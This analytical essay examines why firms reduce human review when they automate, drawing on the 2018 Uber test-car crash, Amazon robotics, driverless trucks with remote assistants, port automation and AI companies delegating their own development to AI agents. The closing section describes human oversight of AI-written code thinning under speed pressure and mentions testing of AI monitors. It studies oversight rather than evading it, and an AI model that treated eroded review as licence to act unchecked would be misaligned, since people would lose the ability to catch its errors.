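Under the review rule from earlier, if delay costs nothing, review pays when e × d × L > c. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors (d), each catch saves the firm $200 (L), and review costs 50 cents per decision (c). If 1% of decisions are wrong (e), review saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $200 = $1.60 per decision, so the firm keeps the reviewer. If a better system gets only 0.2% wrong, review saves 32 cents per decision, which is less than it costs, so the firm drops it.

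| Error rate | Value of review per decision | Firm keeps the reviewer? | Errors per 100,000 decisions | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.60 | Yes | 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.4% | $0.64 | Yes | 400 | 80 |
| 0.3% | $0.48 | No | 300 | 300 |
| 0.2% | $0.32 | No | 200 | 200 |

Customers gain nothing when the system's error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. The system makes 800 fewer errors per 100,000 decisions, but 200 still get through, because the firm removes the reviewer and takes the whole benefit as saved wages. An improvement from 0.4% to 0.3% hurts customers. It takes the error rate below the break-even point of about 0.31%, so the firm removes the reviewer, and nearly four times as many errors get through as before.

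At a 0.2% error rate, the firm is right that review would cost it more than it saves. Review would cost $50,000 per 100,000 decisions and prevent $32,000 of the firm's own losses. But if each error also costs a stranger $300 that the firm never has to pay, catching it is worth $500 in total. Review is then worth 80 cents per decision and costs 50 cents, but the firm still counts only 32 cents of the benefit. With these figures, the total benefit of review exceeds its cost once an error costs outsiders more than $112.50.

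A firm could also replace its human reviewer with machine review, in which another automated system checks the decisions. Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, and an automated checker catches 70% of those errors at a cent per decision. That leaves 0.3% of decisions wrong, so having a person check them too would save the firm 48 cents per decision but cost 50. The firm saves money by keeping only the automated checker, but 300 errors per 100,000 decisions get through, compared with 200 if the person alone had checked them.

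This arithmetic applies equally to a firm that automated for speed or because it couldn't find workers. The cost motive predicts weaker oversight only if cost-minded firms behave differently from the others, such as by looking for savings in review more often or underestimating L. That seems plausible, but it needs evidence from actual firms.

### The second operator in Uber's test cars

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't assign legal blame.

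The automated system had been driving for about 19 minutes. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds beforehand, when it could no longer avoid one. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften a crash, and relied on the person in the driver's seat in such situations.

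That person's phone was streaming a television show. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, and she looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

In early 2017, Uber put two people in each self-driving test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The other, an "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. It told the NTSB that the change let it increase the number of test vehicles, and that a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for the driver to do.

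The NTSB accepted that the tablet made tagging simpler, but the lone operator had more to do than before and had to look away from the road to do it. One software engineer compared the new arrangement to watching a cellphone 10% to 15% of the time, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*.

The tagger's main job was to record data, but a person in the passenger seat can also spot a pedestrian, and would certainly notice the driver watching television. The NTSB saw the tagger as both a way to detect hazards and a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. Similarly, the freight clerk might notice an absurd price while typing it. When Uber simplified the work it had hired taggers to do, it also lost their checks on the road and the driver.

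Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photos while alone in the car told a reporter they would never have done so with a second person there, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). Fired employees have an interest in blaming company policy, though one of the two had reported himself.

Uber's supervision of the operators was also weak. The Tempe site had 254 operators for 40 cars and 16 supervisors, about one for every 16 operators, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and fired nine. Investigators found no evidence that, before the crash, anyone had reviewed a recording of the operator involved,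 who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Uber's trained operators were supposed to keep watch throughout every trip, but the company had little idea how much of that time they spent watching the road, let alone how many hazards they would catch.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning reduced monitoring of a system because it usually works. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also concluded that removing the second operator took away a layer of safety and made the weak supervision more harmful. It did not find that a second operator would have prevented this crash.

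Uber stopped road testing straight away and closed the Tempe operation in May 2018. When it resumed in Pittsburgh that December, it told the NTSB about these changes, among others:

- Two people ride in each car, and the one in the passenger seat has an explicit duty to act as a second monitor.
- A camera system sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor.
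- Nobody spends more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat.
- Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber used to switch off while its system was driving, stays on.

Uber had therefore put a second person back in each car and given someone a routine way to check whether the driver was watching the road. It was also testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where staffing each car with two people cost much less than it would have across a large fleet.

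### Whether Uber did it to save money

Nothing published about the crash establishes that Uber removed the second operator to cut costs. The stated reasons were operational, and Uber says that cost was not a factor. Wired reported that some employees heard the reason was improving technology, while others heard that Uber wanted to stretch labor costs across more miles.

It is reasonable to suspect that cost-cutting weakened oversight at Uber. Morris (2018) points out in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that the company was losing a great deal of money, and that self-driving cars were supposed to help by eliminating drivers' pay. According to Business Insider, Uber could double the miles it got from each pair of operators by splitting them up. That would halve the labor cost per mile, but it would also double the miles the same staff could drive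 in a week, so Uber could have made the change solely to save money or solely to move faster.

The sums make cost a less convincing explanation. Operators earned about $20 to $24 an hour. If all 254 in Tempe worked 40 hours a week at $22, giving each of them a partner would have added around $12 million a year in wages, before benefits. Wired puts the self-driving unit's spending in the hundreds of millions. Managers do cut small items from large budgets, but former employees remember a different pressure that year, with leaders demanding that operators "crush miles". By late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week.

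Uber could also have run fewer cars and put two people in each without hiring anyone. Robbie Miller, an operations manager in the self-driving division, proposed roughly this in an email to executives five days before the crash. Miller wanted a second operator back in every car and thought Uber could cut its fleet by as much as 85% without losing necessary testing, according to Smart Cities Dive. An 85% cut would have left about 6 of the 40 cars in Tempe. If Miller was right, restoring the second operator would mostly have meant driving fewer miles, and Uber seems to have cared more about miles than about a smaller payroll.

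Still, labor must have been a constraint. If operators had been free and unlimited, Uber could have put two in every car and expanded the fleet anyway. The constraint may have been their wages, or the weeks it took to find and train them. Cost is therefore only an inferred motive, and the evidence for speed is stronger.

Uber's other decisions don't suggest it was trying to save on wages either. The company switched off Volvo's emergency braking because its radar and the radar in Uber's driving system could interfere with each other, and doing so saved no wages. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements.

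The crash does illustrate losses that fall on outsiders. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and lost nine months of road testing, and a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part, as Fortune (2019) reported. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The company's L included the settlement and the delay but not most of what Herzberg lost.

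### Amazon's 30 cents an item

Amazon's warehouse plans are much better evidence of a cost motive. In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents in which the company's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. This would save about 30 cents on each item Amazon picks, packs and delivers, according to Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025).

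According to the Times report, which apicciano reproduces in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, Amazon's robotics team expected its plan to cost less than $10 billion and to save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027. Executives told the board that they hoped to avoid adding to the US workforce while selling twice as many products by 2033, which would eliminate the need for more than 600,000 hires. A warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, with a thousand robots, already employed a quarter fewer people than it would have without automation. The company expected that reduction to reach about half in 2026 and planned to copy the design at around 40 sites by the end of 2027.

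Amazon spokeswoman Kelly Nantel objected to the report, saying the documents gave an "incomplete and misleading picture" and appeared to reflect a single team's perspective, according to Fox Business' *Amazon defends ambitious AI strategy that could prevent 600,000 future hires*. Amazon told The Independent that this team isn't involved in hiring. Tye Brady, the company's chief technologist for robotics, called the hiring figures speculation and said current employees wouldn't lose their jobs to robots. Nantel also pointed to 250,000 openings for the holiday season. These are fair objections to a forecast of 2033 headcount, but neither Nantel nor Brady offered a different figure for the saving per item.

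In public, Amazon gives other reasons. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), an announcement on the company's site, mentions fewer repetitive tasks, better safety, higher productivity and faster delivery. Those reasons can all be true, but a team that counts its savings in cents per item shows by doing so that labor costs are also a reason.

A saving of 30 cents per item pays for very little human review. Hourly workers at Shreveport start at $19.50, so 30 cents buys about 55 seconds of work. Having someone look at every item for a minute would use up the whole saving. Amazon can afford to have people handle exceptions, but not approve each step.

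Amazon does keep people around its robots. More than 160 of Shreveport's 2,000 employees are robotics technicians, who earn at least $24.45 an hour, about 25% more than the starting wage. At a warehouse in Tracy, California, where hundreds of robots move goods and sort packages, staff now do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting (Stenlund, 2026, *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*). Project Eluna, an AI agent Amazon announced in 2025, is supposed to help human operators make decisions, so at least by design a person still decides.

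Amazon has an immediate financial reason to pay those technicians, because a jammed robot holds up orders. But a technician who frees a jammed arm isn't necessarily checking whether the right item went into the box. Workers probably used to do some of that checking by accident when they handled the goods. At Shreveport, people barely touch an item once it is in a package.

Automated decisions about staff are a harder test. The Times reporters describe Amazon as a pioneer in using technology to hire, monitor and manage employees, but they don't identify who checks its decisions. A cost-minded firm would have little reason to check them thoroughly. If software wrongly turns down an applicant, the applicant loses a job, but the firm may lose only the small difference in value between that person and the next candidate. If each such mistake costs the firm $50, the error rate is 1%, and review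 again catches 80% of errors, then review saves the firm 40 cents per decision. A review that costs 50 cents would lose money.

There is good evidence that Amazon automates partly to save on labor, but almost none on whether this has weakened its oversight. The workers it plans to do without are mostly people who pick, pack and move goods. Showing that oversight weakened would require figures on errors before and after the robots arrived, including how many of those errors people caught.

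### Recalls, lawsuits and rework

One objection to this argument is that a firm that wants to cut costs should also want to avoid recalls, lawsuits and rework. In the example with a 1% error rate, a firm that dismissed its reviewer would save $50,000 per 100,000 decisions but lose $160,000. A competent cost-cutter would keep the reviewer, and might hire more if better checking paid for itself.

The objection is correct within limits, and Amazon's technicians are an example. It applies best to losses that are frequent, quick to appear and easy to trace to their cause. If a warehouse ships the wrong shoes, customers complain and return them within weeks.

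It works badly for rare disasters. If one decision in a million goes wrong and costs the firm $2 million, a reviewer who catches 80% of these errors is worth $1.60 per decision, the same as in the example with a 1% error rate. But a department that makes 100,000 decisions a year would have such an error only about once in ten years, with a 60% chance of none in any five-year period. A manager who estimates L from the department's own records will probably conclude that the reviewer prevents nothing. Cutting the reviewer will look like a success for years, and the manager may have changed jobs before a costly error occurs.

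A firm under pressure to cut costs is probably more prone to this mistake, since it is looking for savings and the records seem to show one. But a firm in a hurry could make it just as easily. Firms can also overlook smaller warnings without any motive to cut costs. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that Miller complained by email that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that some backup drivers appeared to lack proper vetting or training. Uber had only five days to act on the email, but its managers could have known about a month of damaged cars without it.

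If cost-cutting firms do remove too many reviewers, some of them should later want reviewers back. Uber did, and it restored the role it had cut, though mostly with different people because it had dismissed its Tempe staff in the meantime. The restored role was also more clearly an oversight job. The tagger of 2017 mainly logged data, while the new passenger-seat specialist also had to watch the road and the system.

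That distinction matters when a firm announces that it is rehiring after adopting AI. If it brings back customer-service staff to answer customers, the software probably answered them badly, but the firm may still have nobody checking the replies it leaves to the software. Rehiring would suggest that the firm had cut oversight too far only if the returning staff check, approve or audit the system's work.

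## What happens to oversight when firms automate to cover scarce or unreliable labor

A freight company that automates because it can't find enough drivers has little reason to get rid of the people it has, so it might keep more human checks on its automated trucks than a company that automates to cut wages. But those checks also require staff, which the company is already short of.

In the hopeful prediction, AI takes on work that nobody was doing. The company keeps its remaining workers, because they would be hard to replace, and moves the experienced ones into supervision. It also has no wage saving to protect, since it wasn't paying anyone to fill the vacant jobs. Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that makes self-driving systems for trucks, has done something like this. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told a US senator that Aurora had trained some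 of its former vehicle operators, who held commercial licenses, to assist its trucks remotely. But they already worked for Aurora, not for a freight company short of drivers.

The gloomy prediction is that whatever keeps workers away also keeps reviewers away. If nobody will work nights at a remote depot, nobody will check a screen there at night either. Scarcity also makes review more expensive than the reviewer's wage suggests. Suppose a driver earns $35 an hour and brings in $60 an hour after fuel and other running costs. If no one else can drive the truck, the company loses $60 of business for each hour the driver spends reviewing, and still pays the wage.

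The gloomy prediction fits best where reviewers need the same skills, live in the same places and work the same hours as the missing workers. It may also fit companies that are understaffed for other reasons. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that a former operational manager in Tesla's self-driving test program has sued the company, alleging severe understaffing in Houston. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show whether Tesla couldn't find people or chose not to pay for them.

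### 1,000 exceptions and 400 reviews

Suppose an automated system flags 1,000 cases a day as unusual, and 50 of them contain serious errors. The firm has enough reviewers to check 400 cases properly, and they catch 80% of the errors in those cases. The firm could choose the 400 at random, rank the cases by risk and start at the top, or tell its reviewers to hurry through all 1,000.

| Use of reviewers | Errors seen | Errors caught | Errors missed |
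|---|---|---|---|
| Full staff, all 1,000 cases | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 400 cases at random | 20 | 16 | 34 |
| 400 riskiest cases, good ranking | 40 | 32 | 18 |
| 400 "riskiest" cases, bad ranking | 15 | 12 | 38 |
| All 1,000 cases in a hurry | 50 | 20 | 30 |

In this example, the good ranking puts 40 of the 50 errors among the top 400 cases and recovers two-thirds of what the firm lost by being short of staff. The bad ranking puts only 15 errors in the top 400, which is worse than choosing cases at random. Hurrying gives each case 40% of the usual time, and the table assumes that this halves the detection rate from 80% to 40%. The detection rate would have to stay above 64% for hurrying to beat the good ranking.

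A firm can't tell a good ranking from a bad one if it never reviews the cases ranked low. With the good ranking, 10 errors remain among the bottom 600 cases. If reviewers spent 40 of their 400 daily reviews on a random sample of those 600, they would catch about one error every two days. That is few errors for so many reviews, but within a couple of months the firm would know roughly how many errors its ranking misses.

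The daily average can also hide much lower coverage at night. If a firm can review 350 of the 600 exceptions that arrive by day and 50 of the 400 that arrive at night, it covers 40% overall, but 58% by day and 12.5% at night. This hardly matters for customs forms, because the riskiest ones can wait until morning, but a truck that meets an unfamiliar road closure at 3 a.m. needs an answer from the reviewers working that night.

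How the system handles the other 600 cases matters even more. If it holds them for approval, managers will hear about the delays from customers, whereas errors in cases it lets through may go unnoticed for months. A firm that automated because it was short of people will find the delays especially annoying, since it automated to avoid them.

### Whether the United States is short of truck drivers

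The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, has complained of a driver shortage since the 1980s. According to *Labor Department Analysis Questions Driver Shortage* (Lockridge, 2019), it blames demographic change and a tight labor market, while the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association blames low pay and poor treatment.

Economists have mostly sided with the drivers. In *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?*, Burks and Monaco, who had an article on the claim published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2019, found that the market tends to be tight but works about as well as any other blue-collar labor market. They also argued that high enough wages would end any shortage, as FreightWaves' *Higher wages would end driver shortage* reports.

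*Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), a larger National Academies study ordered by Congress, came to a similar view. It called claims of a long-term shortage "spurious" and attributed the constant turnover to carriers' own business practices, according to FreightWaves' *Driver shortage claim ‘spurious,’ fixation on efficiency causes turnover*. FreightWaves separately reported the study's criticism that the ATA's turnover figures come from a self-selected sample and that nobody can check the ATA's claims because its methods aren't public.

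The ATA disputes the study, as CCJ's *ATA contests new report questioning existence of driver shortage* reports. Its best argument is that turnover differs from shortage. A driver who leaves one carrier for another creates a vacancy without changing the number of drivers in the country, so high turnover neither proves nor disproves a shortage. In *Truck driver pay study falls flat* (2024), OOIDA's magazine Land Line found the study disappointing on pay but was pleased that it undercut the shortage claim.

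Turnover can feel like a shortage to an employer. Quartz's *There is no truck driver shortage in the US* describes carriers that refill almost every driving job each year, with a third of drivers quitting in their first three months. If a carrier with 100 trucks has to replace 90 drivers a year and takes four weeks to fill each job, about seven trucks have no driver at any time. Its recruiters advertise constantly, even though the country may have plenty of licensed drivers.

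High driver turnover is mainly a problem for long-distance carriers that haul full truckloads, which employ only about a fifth of American tractor-trailer drivers. Other carriers keep their drivers much longer, so the turnover probably isn't simply due to truckers being unreliable. Aurora's early routes are long highway runs, the kind of work that drivers quit most often.

The claim of a driver shortage had better support in 2026. The federal government had cracked down on commercial licenses held by foreign nationals and on drivers with poor English. Wages and freight rates rose, mainly because carriers had lost capacity rather than because demand had grown, according to Fong's *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (2026). But rising wages are also how a market ends a shortage, so this one might end before many driverless trucks are on the road.

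Limits on driving hours are another reason to automate. US rules let a truck driver drive for 11 hours before taking 10 hours off, and Aurora runs a 1,000-mile route that takes longer than 11 hours. Live in the Future, a website, estimates that a driverless truck could finish a round trip in about 36 hours, compared with 56 for a human driver. Rest periods delay the truck because a second driver is too expensive or too hard to find, so the motive to save time is also a labor motive. A carrier with plenty of cheap drivers could put two in each cab and keep the truck moving.

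### The observer in Aurora's cabs

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat, though an observer sat in the back on some trips. Less than three weeks later, it moved the observer into the driver's seat. Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, had asked for the change, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025).

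Paccar said it wanted an observer behind the wheel because its trucks contained prototype parts, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Puts ‘Observers’ Back Behind Wheel of Its Self-Driving Trucks*. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the observer wasn't required and that Aurora was respecting Paccar's wishes, Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* reported. Aurora still called the miles driverless because its system did all the driving.

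Aurora removed the observers when it changed trucks. In July 2026 it launched a second generation, using tractors it had bought from another manufacturer, International, and was having a contractor convert. These trucks don't require a person in the cab, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). On longer routes, a roadside specialist may ride in the back to deal with problems such as a burst tire, but not to watch the driving. Days later, Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026) quoted Paccar's chief executive as saying his company had "no plans to take the driver out".

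The supply of drivers doesn't explain these changes. It didn't improve in May 2025, when the observer moved to the front, and if anything it was worse in July 2026, when the observer left. Aurora wanted the cab empty throughout, but the observer stayed for as long as another company, which could refuse to cooperate, insisted on it.

Kodiak, a competitor, runs some trucks with nobody in the cab and others with safety observers. By the end of June 2026, it had 35 trucks with nobody in the cab hauling for a customer in the oil fields of the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico (Kodiak, 2026). In September, its trucks on the highway between Dallas and Houston still carried observers, whom it planned to remove by the end of the year because the trucks were completing the trip without anyone taking over (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). On December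 1, it was still approaching its driverless highway debut (Fisher, *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*, 2026).

The pessimistic prediction is that firms will remove people from remote routes first, and Kodiak did. But its oil-field trucks run on private roads, where they encounter fewer members of the public, so a firm with no labor trouble might have started there too.

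A driver shortage gives firms a strong motive to remove the human observer from automated trucks. The industry says it can't find enough licensed commercial drivers, so a truck that needs one as an observer does almost nothing about the shortage. It doesn't save much money either, so cost gives firms the same motive. The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025) points out that the investment case looks weaker if a company has to pay someone to sit in each truck.

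The hours rules also push in that direction. Aurora told Overdrive (*Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*, 2026) that its observers needn't follow the limits on driving time because its system does the driving. A roadside inspection specialist quoted by Live in the Future agreed, but added that the ordinary limits apply to a safety driver who may need to intervene. A company can therefore keep a person in a moving truck for longer if the job doesn't include preventing accidents. An observer who has sat in a cab for 15 hours probably isn't watching the road very well.

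### How many trucks one person watches

Aurora's remote assistants don't watch every truck. A truck sends a request when it meets something like an unusual road closure, and an assistant replies with information or advice. According to Interiano's letter, the assistants can't steer, brake or accelerate, and the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway.

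That design handles a shortage of reviewers fairly well, since a missing assistant causes a delay instead of a crash. But it only works for problems the truck recognizes. If trucks meet 50 dangerous situations and ask for help in 30, even flawless, instant answers can prevent at most 30 accidents. Drivers also notice things nobody asked them about, such as an odd smell from the brakes or a load that has shifted.

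Aurora staffs its remote desks day and night in 12-hour shifts, with assistants working an average of three and a half shifts a week. At least on paper, this staffing and the job's hiring requirements count against the prediction that firms short of workers will also understaff oversight. Assistants need an ordinary driver's license, five years of driving history and a clean record, and they work in an office in Texas or Pennsylvania. Many more people qualify for that job than for driving a truck from Fort Worth to Phoenix, and they can sleep at home, so a shortage of truckers needn't cause a shortage of remote assistants.

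Staffing one desk all week takes four remote assistants on Aurora's schedule. Aurora (2026) told investors it planned to have 200 trucks in service by the end of 2026. Keeping a person in every cab around the clock on the same schedule would take 800 people. If each remote assistant could handle 20 trucks at once, 40 people would be enough.

The figure of 20 is invented because Aurora hasn't published the real number. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies, including Aurora, about their remote staff. Aurora's reply gave no ratio of assistants to trucks, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. No federal standards govern this work. Kodiak's *America needs autonomous trucks* mentions that staff can watch its trucks from a remote command center, but not that they do.

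The nearest available figure is a second-hand one for robotaxis. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, discusses a report of about 70 remote staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That would be about 43 cars per person, but many of the cars are parked at any given moment. The commenter uses the miles driven to estimate at least 14 moving cars per person. The number could be higher for trucks, which may need help less often on a freeway than taxis do in a city.

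In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that companies talk about remote assistance to avoid accountability for removing safety drivers too early, and that profit depends partly on how many vehicles each person covers. Aurora would reply that its trucks are designed to operate safely without any remote help. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Better staffing wouldn't have prevented that error, since a person was on duty and got it wrong.

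In addition to providing live help, Aurora records each remote session and reviews recordings to improve its product, and its safety staff must analyze any crash that happens during a session. But without figures on how many errors occur and how many are caught, nobody outside the company can tell whether oversight remained effective after the driver was removed. Guthrie (2026), in *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, reports that another truck company has made a selling point of its promise to keep its assistants in the United States, which the public can verify more easily than how much they catch.

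### Strikes and work rules at container terminals

Container terminals automated decades before the trucking industry did. In 1993, a terminal in Rotterdam began using driverless vehicles to carry containers between ships and stacks. Terminal operators usually give cost, safety and steadier operation as their reasons. The safety argument is sound, because vehicles can't run anyone over in a yard where nobody is walking.

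Labor is seldom scarce on the docks. When the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach offered 3,000 casual jobs in 2004, hundreds of thousands of people applied. Employers dislike dockworkers' ability to stop work together. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a raise of about 62% over six years. Employers might well call a workforce that can do this unreliable, but the union would see the strike as bargaining and point to shipping companies' recent record profits.

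Automation doesn't give employers much protection from strikes. In October 2025 the workers who fasten containers to ships in Rotterdam walked out, and ships had to wait at some of the most automated terminals in the world. Control rooms also leave the work to fewer people. If one operator looks after several yard cranes and steps in when a crane can't finish a move, a strike by a few dozen can stop a terminal that used to need hundreds of people.

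Union contracts directly affect oversight at ports. The ILA's contract, which runs until 2030, bars fully automated equipment, defined as machinery "devoid of human interaction". On the West Coast, a 2008 contract let employers automate and gave the union the work of maintaining the new machines. These clauses keep people at the terminal whether the employer automated to save money or to avoid strikes. But they protect jobs more than they protect checking. Pressing a button for every container counts as "interaction", even if the operator doesn't look at anything.

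The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. McKinsey reported in 2018 that automation cut operating costs by 15% to 35% but also cut productivity by 7% to 15%. An operator who accepts slower work in exchange for a smaller wage bill is probably not automating for speed. An operator who also expects fewer strikes might accept the same trade-off, so the figures don't show whether the motive is a smaller wage bill or fewer strikes.

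A 2022 study for the employers' association found that paid hours had grown faster at Southern California's two automated terminals than at the region's other terminals. A union-backed study from the same year estimated that automation had eliminated about 570 full-time jobs a year there in 2020 and 2021. They could both be correct, because a terminal that handles more containers can pay for more hours than before and still need fewer than it would have without automation. Neither study measured how many mistakes the remaining workers caught.

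### Japan's cap on drivers' hours

In April 2024 Japan capped truck drivers' overtime at 960 hours a year to stop overwork in a job known for long hours. The government had warned that without countermeasures the country would lack 14% of the freight capacity it needed that year, and 34% by 2030. Unlike the shortage in the American complaint, this one had a known cause and start date, although higher pay might still have drawn in more drivers.

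Japan also decided in advance what supervision a driverless vehicle needs. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has required an operator to get a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and to appoint a supervisor who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. If the vehicle crashes, the supervisor has to alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene. An operator that can't find supervisors must by law stop the service rather than run the vehicles unsupervised.

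The law sets no fixed number of vehicles per supervisor, though, so firms could assign one person more vehicles to watch. The first service to get a permit, in the town of Eiheiji, had one remote supervisor for three small, slow passenger carts on a former railway line. A truck company on an expressway would want each supervisor to cover many more, and the commissions will have to decide how many vehicles a person can follow at once.

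Japanese truck companies have been slower than American ones to remove drivers from their trucks, even though Japan's driver shortage is more acute. T2, a Japanese startup, began paid trips between the Tokyo and Osaka regions in July 2025 with a driver behind the wheel, so its trucks don't yet relieve the shortage. It aimed to go driverless from fiscal 2027.

### Whether "unreliable" means underpaid

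Firms can often make labor more reliable by paying more. Suppose drivers miss 15% of their shifts and each missed shift costs the carrier $400, an average of $60 per scheduled shift. If an extra $30 a shift in pay reduced absences to 5%, the carrier would save $40 per scheduled shift and come out $10 ahead. If absences fell only to 12%, it would save $12 and lose $18 overall. In the first case, a carrier that automates, citing unreliable drivers, has chosen not to pay for reliable ones, but in the second, this particular raise wouldn't solve its problem.

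American truckload carriers mostly look like the first case, because other trucking firms do keep their drivers. But the carriers can fairly reply that shippers choose on price, so a carrier that raises pay on its own may lose freight to competitors that don't. The job also requires weeks away from home, and some people will quit over that at any realistic wage. Replacing a sudden loss of licensed drivers takes time too, because newcomers need training.

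Drivers and their unions have a fair case too. Quitting and striking are the main ways workers can show an employer that the pay or hours are too bad, and an employer that replaces them with machines never has to improve either. Unions can also challenge the rules that allow automation. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters sued to repeal California's new rules for self-driving trucks, and that days later the state issued its first test permits to Aurora and Kodiak.

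The cost of strikes is harder to estimate than the cost of absences. A terminal could avoid most strikes by agreeing to the union's demands, so in that sense they are also a matter of cost. But the employer may worry less about the average cost than about a few days when everything stops, and a raise this year doesn't rule out a strike when the contract expires. Unreliability is a separate reason to automate when the firm fears the interruption itself and can't prevent it at a reasonable price. Otherwise, the firm is automating mostly to cut costs.

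A firm's reason for automating affects who is left to check the system's work. A carrier whose drivers quit over pay and night shifts will probably lose reviewers too if it offers them the same conditions. Aurora offers its remote assistants bonuses and company shares, so it evidently expects to need financial incentives to keep them. A firm that automates to escape strikes may be tempted to put its reviewers where the union can't call them out on strike. Half of Waymo's remote assistants already work overseas, so the arrangement is practical, though Waymo hasn't given strikes as a reason for it.

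## The case that the pursuit of speed removes human review

A freight company could have as many reviewers as it wanted and still find review too slow. Suppose a clerk takes 60 minutes to prepare a customs file and a colleague takes 10 minutes to check it. If the company then gives the preparation to an AI agent that needs one minute, the 10-minute check goes from 14% of the total time to 91%.

| Who prepares the file | Time with review | Time without review | Time saved by dropping review |
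|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 70 minutes | 60 minutes | 14% |
| AI agent | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 91% |

Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who wrote about it in 1967. The steps you don't speed up limit how fast the whole process can get. The agent makes the company's process 6.4 times faster, but even an instant agent would make it only 7 times faster, because the check would still take 10 of the original 70 minutes. Dropping the check would have made little difference when a clerk did the work, but with the agent it makes the process 11 times faster. A manager who had never thought about the check now has a strong reason to look at it, even if reviewers cost nothing.

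The company can solve part of the problem by hiring. A reviewer who checks six files an hour could keep up with six clerks, but the agent prepares 60 files an hour and needs ten reviewers. With nine, the queue grows by six files an hour, and after eight hours a new file waits 53 minutes for its 10-minute check. Paying for a tenth reviewer would eliminate the queue, but each file would still take at least 11 minutes unless several people split the work on it.

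Auditing files afterwards doesn't delay the work, but faster work can reduce the share of files that are audited. The agent produces 60 times as many files as one clerk did, so an audit team that stays the same size checks one-sixtieth of the share it used to, even though no one decided to cut auditing.

### The handover inside AI companies

AI companies have handed over more of their own work to AI than most firms have, and they talk openly about speed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems "is speeding up our work". In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that one employee described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible". Engineers at these companies are also expensive, so speed is unlikely to be the only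 reason for delegating it.

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and the monitors that watch them, compiled the companies' disclosures. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents at Anthropic began working more hours than employees in March 2026 and worked six times as many by August, while software engineers' code commits (batches of saved changes) rose fivefold in six months. If the same people spent the same total time reviewing five times as many commits, a commit that used to get 10 minutes would get two.

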